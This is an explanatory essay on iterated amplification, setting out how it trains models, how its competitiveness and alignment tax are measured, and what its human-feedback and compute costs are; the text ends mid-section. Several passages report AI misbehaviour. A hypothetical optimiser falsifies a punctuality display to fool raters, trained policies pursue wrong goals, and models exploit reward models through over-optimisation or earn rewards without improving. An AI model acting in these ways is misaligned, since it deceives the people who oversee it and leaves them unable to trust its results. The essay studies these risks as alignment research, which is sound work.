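# The competitiveness of iterated amplification: training cost and performance

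## How iterated amplification works and what it has to compete with

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot perform or judge well by themselves. A person answers a question with help from several copies of the model being trained. The model learns to give the same answer on its own, and in the next round the person works with copies of the improved model. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, is its main proponent, and much of the literature calls it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. The method comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people using them want. Christiano hoped to produce a system far more capable than any person, with human judgement supplying the training signal throughout.

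Christiano has pointed out that anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI system by building a spreadsheet instead, so the question is how much a developer must give up for safety. A developer who does not care about alignment can use unrestricted training, meaning whatever method yields the most capable model. A method that ties the model to human judgement may need more money or time, or may produce a weaker model. Iterated amplification is competitive if it can keep up with unrestricted training despite this restriction.

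### Building a training signal out of easier questions

Every machine learning method needs a training signal, a measure of how well the model is doing. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a program can score millions of games without help. For sorting photographs, people can supply the correct labels. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither rules nor human labels can provide this signal, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network.

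One of their examples is the choice between two designs for a town's public transit system. A model trained to imitate the town's planner will share the planner's judgement, which may be far from the best possible. Training on how real networks turned out means waiting about ten years for each new data point. Passenger satisfaction scores arrive quickly, but they are only a proxy for what the town cares about, and a model that optimizes them hard enough may raise them by keeping up appearances or manipulating passengers.

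Iterated amplification gets its training signal from the planner, who has help from copies of the model. Call the human H and the model X. When H is asked "which plan is better?", H first asks which plan is more useful to passengers, and a copy of X answers. Another copy compares the costs, and a third looks for things that could go wrong. H reads the three answers and decides. This step is called amplification, and the combination of H with several copies of X, written Amplify(H, X), is the amplified system. In the next step, distillation, X is trained to produce H's final answer given only the original question.

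H has to weigh a shorter wait at the bus stop against a higher bill, and no outside measure determines how much waiting time is worth how much money. The goal of the task is defined only by how H combines the pieces, so X learns what H values while learning how to compare bus plans. This is the main difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes down a reward first and then trains a capable agent to maximise it.

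Consulting H for every training example would be far too expensive. The 2018 version of the method therefore runs four processes side by side:

1. A question comes up, such as the one about the buses. H asks X a subquestion, reads the reply, asks the next one, and after a fixed number of these writes a final answer. The system stores the full transcript, including every subquestion H chose.
2. A separate model, the human predictor (H′), trains on those transcripts. It learns which subquestion H would ask next and what H would conclude from the replies.
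3. The human predictor takes H's place. It splits up new questions, sends the parts to X, combines the replies, and saves each question together with its final answer.
4. X trains on these saved pairs by supervised learning, that is, by learning to predict the answer from the question.

The human predictor has an easier task than X. It has to predict that a planner would ask about construction delays and how the planner would use the reply, but not which bus plan is better, so Christiano and colleagues expected it to need much less data. It must be updated continually because X keeps changing, and H will respond differently to good answers about construction delays than to the nonsense X produced at the start.

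X starts out producing nonsense, so H gets useless replies to most subquestions and can answer only what a person can answer alone, such as which of two budget totals is smaller. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then hand that kind of question to X and work on something a little harder, such as which plan costs less once maintenance is included, and X learns that too. Throughout this process, the amplified system is modestly better than X, and X keeps learning to match it.

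Suppose H always asks five subquestions and X copies the amplified system perfectly, which no real model would do. An answer from H alone represents one person's consideration. After one round, an answer from X represents six people's, because it combines H's work with that of five helpers who each did what H would have done. The next round gives 1 + 5 × 6 = 31, and the one after that 156. After ten rounds, a single answer represents about 12.2 million acts of human consideration, although H only asks five questions and reads five replies in each round. Christiano and colleagues describe the result, if all goes well, as an approximation to an exponentially large team of copies of H. The ideal limit, which Christiano calls HCH (for "humans consulting HCH"), is an endless tree of humans who answer questions by consulting one another.

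### What the scheme assumes, and what comes out of it

All of this assumes that a human can coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than a single copy. The improvement can be small. If ten copies working together give answers only ten per cent better than one copy does, X can still learn from the amplified system. The copies can also work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be one that can be done in parallel. Christiano and colleagues took support from the fact that human organisations often outperform individuals despite careers and office politics, which copies of X don't have.

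The analogy is limited because members of a human organisation learn on the job and carry what they learned into the next meeting, while a copy of X is given only its own subquestion. The most contested question about iterated amplification is probably whether work split up this way can match the work of one mind handling the whole task.

X must also practise on everything H might ask it, including questions that don't interest the trainers themselves. If the training set contains only choices between bus plans, X never gets good at estimating waiting times and answers H's subquestions about them poorly. Christiano and colleagues leave it to the system's designer to choose the right mixture of questions. The material behind a question can be more than H could ever read. For example, H may read a few pages of a hundred-page plan and ask X about the rest.

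Iterated amplification produces an ordinary model, which matters a good deal for competitiveness. The tree of subquestions is used only in training. After that, X answers directly, as fast as any other model of its size, and it may well solve the problem in a way that looks nothing like H's method. Christiano and colleagues regard this as essential, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving it whole. In principle, then, the only disadvantages are the extra resources needed for training and whatever performance X loses when it tries to copy a slower and better system.

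AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, had already succeeded with a similar loop. It uses a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, then trains the network to predict which move the search will choose. The search is the amplification step, and the training is the distillation step. In AlphaZero, though, the rules of the game determine who won. Iterated amplification has no such external check, so good results in board games are little evidence that H's judgement can keep the training on track for questions about buses. Christiano and colleagues showed that a loop without an external reward can work on small algorithmic puzzles, using a hand-written program in place of H. They noted that these experiments did not test whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

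Iterated amplification now falls under what researchers at Google DeepMind call amplified oversight, a term for any technique in which AI helps people supervise AI, including debate between models and AI critics that point out flaws. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a simple version in which people judged whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker got 87.7% of 1,918 sentences right, while people working without it got 80.6% by majority vote. When the researchers gave human raters only the sentences on which the AI was unsure, the combined accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when those raters could also see the evidence the AI had found.

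That mildly supports the assumption behind amplification, since people and AI together beat the AI alone. But raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied on it too much, and showing them only the evidence helped until they had gained practice. Jain and colleagues measured the accuracy of ratings, which corresponds to one amplification step at most. Iterated amplification needs a similar gain in every round, and the model gets harder to improve on each time.

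### The unaligned benchmark

Whether a system is competitive depends on what it is compared with. In 2018 Christiano described in some detail a possibly unsafe system that he used as a benchmark for his own research. He reasoned that the further a safe system falls short of this benchmark, the more pressure everyone faces to give up on safe systems and accept the risk of unsafe ones.

The benchmark for iterated amplification is an AlphaZero-style system applied to the real world. It has a generative model, which predicts what the system's cameras and other sensors will show after each action, and a reward function. To train the reward function, people score sequences of actions together with the predicted observations, and a network learns to predict their scores. Trainers show people the sequences that the system rates most promising, because human feedback is most useful there. As in AlphaZero,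 search improves both a policy, which proposes actions, and a value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given point. The system searches through many possible sequences of actions, finds those that people would rate highly, and learns to choose them directly next time.

Christiano thought it plausible that such a system, with very powerful networks, would decisively outcompete humans. It can search through long plans that no person would have thought of, and it can find plans that nobody understands.

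That also makes it dangerous. If it ran the town's buses, the raters could at first see why it moved a stop. As it improved, they would stop understanding the reasons for single actions and could only judge whether the predicted results looked good on the screen. Buses running on time would look good, but so would a punctuality display that the system had learned to falsify. What the sensors show is less constrained than what the town is really like, so a strong enough search may be able to change the display more easily than the town. Christiano saw no way to fix this by writing a better reward. Rewarding the system for leaving people in control requires telling real control from the appearance of it, and rewarding it for good outcomes requires people to evaluate the state of the whole world, far into the future.

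His other worry is that the networks may learn the wrong goals, since many different sets of goals would produce good scores in every training situation. A policy with the wrong goals would behave well until it met a situation unlike those in training, and would then pursue those goals very competently. Similarly, the learned reward function may assign a very high value to some bad outcome that no rater ever saw.

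These arguments concern systems that did not exist in 2018, and they rest partly on what Christiano himself called an intuition, that very strong optimisation towards a slightly wrong target often ends badly. Competitiveness matters whether or not the arguments are right, as long as some developer might build the benchmark or something like it.

Christiano hoped to turn this design into one that is nearly as good and does nothing terrible. Amplification would supply the oversight, and further training techniques would remove bad behaviour even on rare inputs. He said the competitiveness of the result depends on three properties.

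- The safe system's predictions must be at least as good as the benchmark's. The benchmark learns directly from raw observations, and if it picks up from ticket data that a certain kind of route change drives passengers away, the safe system must be able to predict that as well, whether or not any chain of questions and answers would have brought the pattern to light.
- Worst-case training, which aims at good behaviour on even the most unusual input, must leave average performance intact. A bus planner that has become so cautious that it never moves a stop would fail here.
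- The additions must bring little overhead, above all in computation.

The benchmark is eight years old, and unrestricted training has advanced since then, but the demand does not depend on the details of the 2018 design. Christiano later said that he wants to compete with all of reinforcement learning and with deep learning more broadly, and he thought it plausible that large-scale imitation would become the main approach. He would count it as success if people trained aligned systems that look basically the same as the unaligned ones they would otherwise have trained. Iterated amplification therefore has to compete with whatever unrestricted training can produce at the time.

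### Measures of competitiveness

Researchers use several overlapping sets of terms for the gap between a safe AI system and its rival. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) introduced a distinction, which later writers have also used, between training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A proposal is training competitive if a team or group of teams with a reasonable lead could use its training method without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system, assuming the proposal works, would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

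A method can pass one test and fail the other. Hubinger applied both to the imitative form of iterated amplification, in which X learns by copying. He thought it would probably be training competitive for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but probably not for fine motor control. He thought its performance competitiveness depended on whether the ideal tree of humans can break down every hard problem into easier ones. If it can, the method should perform well. If some problems need flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, the method fails the performance test, even if training costs little.

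Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had divided competitiveness differently two months earlier. He calls a system performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or operate than they do, and date-competitive if developers can have it sooner, or not much later. He separates cost from date because the importance of each depends on the kind of race. In one scenario he imagines, AI capability explodes within a single project, and a rival system that is twice as capable and half the price but takes a hundred days longer to build loses. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually across several decades, a hundred days matter little, and cost and performance decide the outcome.

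Kokotajlo rated iterated amplification as decently date-competitive but weaker on cost and performance. He called these ratings hot takes, and they deserve little weight. One reader saw no reason to expect the method to perform poorly, since it aims to produce a system that can do any useful work a person could do given plenty of time. Kokotajlo replied that such a system would still fall substantially short of full superintelligence, which is a fair point if unrestricted training would reach it.

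Christiano also replied in the LessWrong comments on *Three kinds of competitiveness*. He usually combines cost and performance into a single figure, "competitive with X% overhead", because in most cases a developer can get better performance by spending more. Even for nuclear weapons, he noted, one can ask how much more a similarly destructive campaign with conventional explosives would cost. He added that the figure works best for small differences. Seventy successive improvements of ten per cent each amount to roughly a thousandfold improvement, but it is unclear what it would mean to sensibly spend a thousand times more on the old technology.

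Kokotajlo replied that how much quality is worth relative to price depends on the situation. In a gradual economic takeover, a system twice as intelligent might be worth as much as one at a quarter of the price. In a struggle between a few powerful factions, where the best strategic advice wins, it might be worth as much as one at a hundredth of the price. If so, a single percentage depends on an unstated assumption about the kind of competition.

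In the same 2020 discussion, Christiano, the main proponent of iterated amplification, said the goal was for the method to be competitive in both cost and performance, to within an overhead of about 10%. He left open whether this was possible, and said that the best implementation at the time would be neither competitive nor reliably aligned as systems scaled up.

### The alignment tax

The shortfall is commonly called the alignment tax. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry on the term defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. According to the entry, Christiano divides the possible responses into finding ways to get people to pay the tax and reducing it. Iterated amplification is an attempt to reduce it.

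Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions from human feedback, cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on.

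The three vocabularies line up fairly well:

| Where a safe system may fall short | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of the finished system | performance competitiveness | performance competitiveness | performance tax |
| Money and effort to build it | training competitiveness | cost competitiveness | development tax |
| Delay until it is ready | training competitiveness | date competitiveness | time-to-deployment tax |
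| Cost of running it | no separate term | cost competitiveness | performance tax, after conversion |

The last entry in the table refers to Leike's conversion, which gives Christiano's single figure a concrete meaning. Suppose the unaligned model performs at level Z on some ability and the aligned model performs at a lower level, Z′. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at the time of use to reach Z, the tax is T%. The extra computation might go into best-of-n sampling, where the model produces n answers and the user keeps the best. If the aligned model must always produce two answers to match one from the unaligned model, it uses twice as much computation, and the tax is 100%.

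Leike's next example does not follow the same rule. He writes that if the model needs best-of-4 on 10% of all tasks, the tax is 4 × 10% = 40%. But one of the four samples is the answer the model would have produced anyway. Out of a hundred tasks, ninety take one sample each and ten take four, which makes 130 samples where the rival needs 100, so the tax is 30%. In general, if a share p of the tasks needs n samples, the tax is p × (n − 1). Multiplying p by n, as Leike does, would put the tax for always sampling twice at 200% instead of 100%. His figure is right only if the model discards its first answer on the hard tasks and then draws four new ones.

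The slip is harmless, but the conversion leaves out two steps. Somebody has to know which tenth of the tasks needs the extra samples, and then pick the best of the four answers. For a chatbot, an automatic score that takes little compute may be enough. But people cannot reliably pick the better of two bus plans, which is why they would turn to iterated amplification. The conversion also assumes that more samples will close the gap. If the safe system lacks an ability altogether, no number of samples will supply it, and the tax has no finite value. Christiano's remark about spending a thousand times more applies here too.

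A performance tax can also be negative. According to Leike, people on average clearly preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the larger model had not been trained to help them. Iterated amplification could also have a negative performance tax on tasks where no other method has a usable training signal.

Recent technical papers use the term more narrowly. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. This is easy to measure and suits methods that adjust a finished model, but it leaves out money and time. It also fits iterated amplification poorly, because amplification can be the main source of the model's abilities, so there may be no finished model to compare against. The right comparison would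 be with the model that unrestricted training could have produced on the same budget. Unless someone trains that model too, the size of the tax is an estimate.

Under Christiano's strictest standard, an alignment method succeeds if its additional costs are sublinear, meaning that the share of resources going to alignment research and run-time overhead shrinks towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. For example, a method whose extra cost equals the square root of the total budget would qualify, because it would take 10% of a budget of 100 units but 1% of a budget of 10,000. A method that always adds 10% would not qualify, although it would meet the goal he named for iterated amplification in 2020. A one-off research effort would qualify however large it was, provided the result worked for every later system.

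He knew this was a lot to ask, and he expected that society would eventually be willing to make some sacrifice for reliable alignment. He chose the strict version partly because one can usually tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but can rarely predict how far an uncompetitive one will fall short.

The computation needed to produce training answers grows with the model, because each answer X trains on takes several runs of X and of the human predictor. The amount of human input might not grow with it. The human predictor has to learn how people break up questions and weigh the answers, and if that skill stays much the same while X improves, human judgement could become a small part of the total training cost.

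## How many human judgements the training needs

Human time is harder to increase than anything else iterated amplification uses. A developer can buy more chips to get more computation, and can run copies of a model overnight. The planner in the bus example has perhaps 2,000 working hours in a year, and the town may have only one planner.

Many machine learning projects avoid collecting new human judgements by reusing data. Once people have labelled a million photographs, anyone can train any number of image classifiers on them. Christiano's essay *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital, explains why feedback on a model's own answers is harder to reuse. The scores apply only to the answers that people scored, and another model will give different ones. Even a single model changes as it learns, and soon gives answers that nobody has scored. People therefore have to keep supplying feedback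 throughout training. Christiano thought this expense was an especially hard constraint on research into keeping AI under control, because several of the methods he considered promising depend on a great deal of human involvement.

### What the human predictor saves

Iterated amplification needs fewer human judgements mainly because the human predictor, H′, takes over splitting questions and combining replies.

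One puzzle from the 2018 experiments shows why this part of the work can take so little data. A permutation of 64 items maps each item to an item in the same set, with no two items mapped to the same one. The task is to find where an item ends up after the permutation is applied, say, 20 times. H asks where the item ends up after ten steps, then where ten more steps lead from there. For an odd number of steps, H adds a single step at the end. This method works for every permutation, and it is all that H′ has to learn. X has a much harder job because it must name the final item in one go.

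Christiano and colleagues counted the calls to H during training on each of five such puzzles. The last column shows the total time if each call took a person five minutes.

| Puzzle | Calls to H | Hours at five minutes a call |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a permutation many times | 7,000 | 583 |
| Working out a value from a chain of definitions | 6,000 | 500 |
| Finding the label of a connected group of points | 20,000 | 1,667 |
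| Finding the distance between two points in a network | 24,000 | 2,000 |
| Adding up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 | 833 |

Ordinary supervised learning, given the correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples for the same puzzles. At five minutes each, ten million examples would take one person more than 800,000 hours, or over 400 working years, while the 24,000 calls for the network puzzle would take about a year. Iterated amplification took somewhat longer to train and used roughly twice as much computation per question.

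The hours are hypothetical because these runs used a hard-coded program in place of a human. The program split every question of a given type in the same way, which no planner would do. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need far more examples, since imitating a person might take a high-quality language model. They still expected the saving to carry over in some form, reasoning that splitting a question with X's help must be easier than answering it without X. That is a good reason to expect some saving, but it doesn't show how much. If planners' habits are nearly as hard to learn as planning itself, H′ saves very little.

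In 2018, H′ started with no knowledge. Today it can start as a language model already trained on a great many planning documents, which should be able to predict fairly well what a planner would ask first.

### A test with paid labellers

The first large test with real people came three years later. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise entire novels. A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model summarised each passage. The model then summarised batches of ten to thirteen of those summaries, and repeated this step until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages and, at the next level, 20 batches of summaries.

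Hired labellers wrote summaries for the model to imitate and chose the better of two summaries that the model had written. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which summary a labeller would prefer. The reward model then scored the many summaries that the main model produced during reinforcement learning. A program did all the splitting, so the project had no human predictor of the 2018 kind, and the labellers taught the model only how to summarise the text it was given.

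Wu and colleagues found that, at the bottom level, labellers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. To spread out the reading time, each labeller usually made three comparisons per passage, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison. Higher up the tree, writing one summary took 10 to 15 minutes, as did a set of three comparisons. Five minutes a call is therefore a fair guess for work like this, though probably not for transit planning.

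A labeller took more than 12 hours to read a whole novel and another hour to summarise it. The project collected about 100,000 summaries and comparisons, and Wu and colleagues estimated that labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books in the same time. The total was therefore at most roughly 26,000 hours, or about 13 working years.

As the model improved, comparisons became a better use of people's time than written summaries. In a test on the opening passages with a smaller model, 5,000 written summaries plus 5,000 comparisons did about as well as 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, the model was clearly better than one trained on 20,000 written summaries, even though a comparison took about a third as long to make as a summary.

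Labellers gave a score of 6 out of 7 to over 5% of the best model's book summaries and to some human summaries, but on average the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones. Judgements from higher levels of the tree helped less than Wu and colleagues had hoped. A model trained only on the first batch of passages and the summary above them did about as well on whole books as a model trained on all levels. The last large model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than its predecessor, and the researchers did not find out why.

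They observed that labellers agreed with one another less often when working from incoherent summaries, so an hour of labelling gave a less reliable signal while the model's work at lower levels was still poor. H would face the same difficulty early in iterated amplification, when X's replies are mostly nonsense.

Labelling also took less time because the labellers judged each summary only against the text one level below it, without reading the whole book. An error in a low-level summary could therefore reach the final summary even if labellers rated the summaries highly at every step. Wu and colleagues would have liked labellers to be able to check the original, but their models could not read enough text at once, and the task would have become harder for the labellers.

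### Asking people only where it helps

Christiano's essay suggested three ways to make human feedback go further. The first is to train an evaluator to predict people's ratings, and use it to train the main model while people continue rating. Christiano noted that comparisons have one advantage over scores here, because "better than the other answer" still makes sense as answers improve, while a fixed scale has to be adjusted. The second is to combine the ratings with other kinds of data that are easier to collect. The third, called active learning, is to have people rate the cases the model learns most from.

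The evaluator is a reward model like the one for the novels. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already shown in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that the idea could work. They used people's choices between pairs of short clips to train agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

Active learning fits easily into iterated amplification. Hubinger points out that H need not answer every question in the amplification step. The model can answer some fraction of the questions instead, more often when it is confident, and he considers the resulting procedure effectively the same. The Google DeepMind fact-checking test similarly sent people only the sentences on which an AI was unsure.

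*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) measured how much this can save when a chatbot is trained on people's preferences. The chatbot writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model in a group votes for the best one. If the votes are widely spread, the prompt goes to the oracle, the source of the expensive judgements. If the models mostly agree, their average prediction supplies the label. The chatbot trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on the oracle's, so that they don't learn from their own mistakes.

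On three small models, AERO used 30 to 40% fewer oracle judgements than the strongest earlier method and did at least as well on a standard test of instruction-following. With the largest of the three, which has eight billion parameters, it scored 44.4% after 18,300 judgements. The earlier method needed 27,300 for the same score, and a simple method that consulted the oracle on every prompt scored only 40.5% after 38,400. When Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but chose them at random, the results were worse at every number of judgements tested, so AERO's choice of prompts contributed to the saving.

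Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report a much larger gain. At Google DeepMind they trained a nine-billion-parameter model on choices between two answers. The usual approach, which they call offline, collects every choice about answers from the original model, then trains a reward model, then trains the chatbot. Their method updates both models after every 64 choices. For each prompt it generates 16 answers and collects a choice between the two on which 100 slightly different versions of the reward model disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 choices it matched the offline approach at 200,000.

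They also project that a million choices would be as effective as a billion with the offline approach. This projection deserves little weight because they had 200,000 training prompts, and the billion comes from extending a simple curve about 5,000 times beyond the range in which they tested that approach.

Both studies used a reward model in place of human judges. AERO's always gives the same verdict on the same pair. Asghari and colleagues built theirs on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and added some randomness, which is closer to how people behave. Wu and colleagues' labellers agreed on which of two model-written summaries was better in nearly 80% of cases, so a second labeller would have disagreed with the first in roughly one case in five. Part of a budget for human judgements goes on resolving such disagreements.

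A harder problem for iterated amplification is that disagreement among reward models reveals only some of their mistakes. If all the models have learned the same error about bus timetables, their outputs will agree, and the question will never reach the planner.

### Why people cannot judge once and leave

A reward model is a proxy for the people whose judgements it learned from, and a model that trains against it for long enough will learn to exploit its errors. Suppose the planner gave high marks to plans with a detailed timetable, because among the early plans only the careful ones had one. The reward model learns to score detailed timetables highly, and X learns to attach one to every plan, including plans for which the town has no drivers. The reward model's scores keep rising while the planner's opinion of the plans falls. This is called over-optimisation, and more training against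 the same reward model makes it worse.

The human predictor, H′, is also a proxy, standing in for H. In the 2018 version, X is trained only to copy the answers that H′ puts together. Training doesn't reward X for finding answers that H′ would overrate, so the pressure on H′ is weaker. But Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximise it. X would then have the same incentive to find overrated answers as the bus planner has with its timetables.

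Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied how often an expert has to step in to prevent this. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, learned to write short stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, learned to plan experiments in alignment research, using proposals from research training programmes. Both tasks call for about 1,000 words of writing that no program can mark. Larger Claude models, Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans, stood in for the human expert. They wrote a detailed critique of each piece they reviewed and gave it a score out of 100. A copy of the small model served as the proxy and graded most of the output.

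Having the expert grade everything gave the best possible result and took on the order of 100,000 judgements. It raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Ye and Benton report every other method's gain as a share of this gain, and call that share the performance gap recovered.

Training only on the proxy recovered 8% of the gap for the stories and 39% for the plans, or about 3 and 7 points out of 100. These figures overstate what the proxy can achieve by itself, because Ye and Benton used the expert to find the point just before quality began to fall. Without that check, training would have continued into over-optimisation, which began within a few hundred steps.

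They then tried teaching the proxy in two ways. The first, which takes fewer resources, leaves the proxy's weights unchanged and gives it a rubric, a written marking guide based on the expert's critiques. The second fine-tunes the proxy (trains it further) on the critiques themselves.

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 8% of the gap | 39% of the gap |
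| Proxy with a rubric | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgements | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For the plans, the rubric did no better than the proxy alone. For the stories, it helped at first, but further revisions added little. Experts made most of their judgements in this approach to check for over-optimisation and choose between candidate proxies, rather than to train the proxy.

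Fine-tuning worked much better, but only with thousands of critiques at the start. With only a few, the proxy agreed with the expert less than it had before. After this initial training, the expert graded a new batch of the model's latest work every few hundred steps, and the proxy trained on those grades too. For the stories, the version that needed the fewest critiques used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 at each update.

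The written critiques mattered a good deal. When Ye and Benton gave the proxy the same number of examples with only the expert's scores, training began to over-optimise within 200 steps after every update. A proxy that saw only the expert's critiques did as well as one that saw both. This is encouraging because human experts may find it easier to explain what is wrong with a plan than to give it a precise score.

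The clearest evidence that an expert cannot give all the feedback at the start comes from a smaller experiment. Ye and Benton retrained the story writer from scratch with proxies from different stages of the earlier run. The proxy that had seen only the untrained model's stories failed to recover the full gap, while those that had also seen critiques of later, better stories succeeded. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories, and the difference appeared only after several hundred steps, when the stories had changed. Starting over also matters because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse.

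Asghari and colleagues' work also supports this, since part of their gain over the offline approach came from collecting choices about the chatbot's current answers. But earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed, even with new choices still coming in. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

Ye and Benton also tested having the expert concentrate on the pieces that the proxy found hardest to grade, and it made no difference. This seems to contradict AERO, but they tested it only for rubrics and for sample gradings shown to the proxy, which can draw on no more than about ten pieces at a time, whereas AERO's reward models trained on thousands of selected judgements. We don't yet know whether careful selection would also help a proxy that learns from thousands of critiques.

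Even with the good results, training would take a lot of expert time. If an alignment researcher needed half an hour to assess an experiment plan, 100,000 assessments would take 50,000 hours. A tenth of that is 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of one researcher's time, for a single type of task. The study covered only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, and its expert was much more capable than the model in training. In iterated amplification, X is supposed to overtake the human, who then needs help from copies of X to judge its work at all. This makes each judgement slower.

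### Feedback from models

Letting models do more of the judging would save more human time. *Constitutional* approaches and AI critics are common in industry, and a few recent experiments have tested model judging without expert oversight. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examined training on reasoning problems without an answer key. Models were instead rewarded for being confident in their answers, or for agreeing with the majority of their own attempts. With prolonged training, only a model already specialised in mathematics improved, and only with the majority vote. The others learned to earn the reward without getting better at the problems.

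Model-written comments look more useful than model-made rewards. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model criticise a stronger model's answers and let the stronger model revise them. On 60 competition maths problems, the stronger model's score on a single try rose from 43 to 45, although the critic alone solved only 24. On a test of following precise instructions, it rose from 62% to 72%. Some of this gain probably came from the second attempt, which the model without a critic did not get. When the researchers deliberately reused the most harmful critiques on the instruction test, the stronger model still did better than with no critique, but on a set of hard science questions the worst critiques wiped out the gain.

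For training, Jin and colleagues therefore kept only critiques that were relevant and led to a correct revised answer. On a mathematics problem, an answer key can show whether the revised answer is correct. There is no answer key for two bus plans, so the planner would have to check the revisions, which would take up the time the critic was meant to save.

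## Computing cost, number of rounds and calendar time

When a model makes a judgement in place of the planner, the developer uses computation instead of working hours. Iterated amplification does this for almost every answer X trains on, because H′ and X must produce the answer before X can train on it.

### What one training answer costs

The simplest rival already has the correct answers, so it spends computation only on training. Say that one training pass, in which the model reads a question with its answer and adjusts its weights, costs c_train. A developer who uses each answer m times then spends m × c_train on it. Iterated amplification costs that much too, but it also has to produce the answer, which takes n calls to a model at a cost of c_call each. Dividing the total cost of iterated amplification by the rival's cost gives the overhead ratio R:

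R = 1 + (n × c_call) / (m × c_train)

For each answer in the 2018 puzzles, Christiano and colleagues called X and H′ between 3 and 10 times each, so n was between 6 and 20. They trained on each answer about ten times before deleting it, so m was about 10. If a call takes as much compute as a training pass, R lies between 1.6 and 3. A common rule of thumb is that a call takes a third as much, because training must also work out how to change each weight, and R then lies between 1.2 and 1.7. Christiano and colleagues estimated R at roughly 2, since producing an answer took about as long as all the training on it.

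The overhead stayed that low because H′ asked few questions and X trained on each answer many times. It rises quickly when either condition fails:

| Calls per answer (n) | R if X trains on each answer ten times | R if X trains on each answer once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 11 |
| 100 | 11 | 101 |
| 300 | 31 | 301 |
| 1,600 | 161 | 1,601 |

The table assumes that a call costs as much as a training pass. At a third of that cost, the 101 becomes about 34.

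The bottom row is realistic. AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, used 1,600 steps of search to pick each move that its network learned from. Christiano described the program as a proof of concept for amplification in a 2017 essay, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. DeepMind could justify that much computation because the search made the program strong.

Iterated amplification saves a lot of computation because earlier rounds train X to answer subquestions directly. In the earlier example with five subquestions, an answer after ten rounds represents about 12.2 million acts of human consideration, but producing it takes only five calls to X and the matching work by H′. The depth of the tree therefore doesn't affect n.

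A developer can also choose n. The amplified system only has to be a little better than X, so H′ could ask three questions about a bus plan instead of three hundred, though training would then take more rounds. The number of times each answer can be reused is harder to control, because X keeps improving. An answer from last week may be worse than the one the amplified system would give today, and X gains little from training on the same answer a tenth time.

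### Reading the plan once

Much of the work in answering a question about a hundred-page plan is reading the plan, so Christiano and colleagues split the model X into two parts. One reads the background material and stores the result, and the other uses the stored result to answer questions. A single reading can then be used for all the subquestions about a plan and for different training questions about it.

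Suppose reading the plan takes 100 units of computation and answering a question takes 1. Ten subquestions take 1,010 units if X rereads the plan for each one, but 110 if it reads the plan once. In the 2018 experiments, reusing the reading in this way made training about ten times faster.

A rival can also train on many questions about one document, so only the part of that gain that comes from subquestions narrows the gap. That part disappears when the subquestions need different documents, as they would if the planner wanted to compare the proposal with twenty projects in other towns.

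### The rival has to pay for its attempts too

For tasks other than puzzles with known answers, the main rival to iterated amplification is outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model writes an attempt, something scores the result, and the model trains on the attempt. The developer pays for the computing to produce every attempt, much as it does for every answer in iterated amplification.

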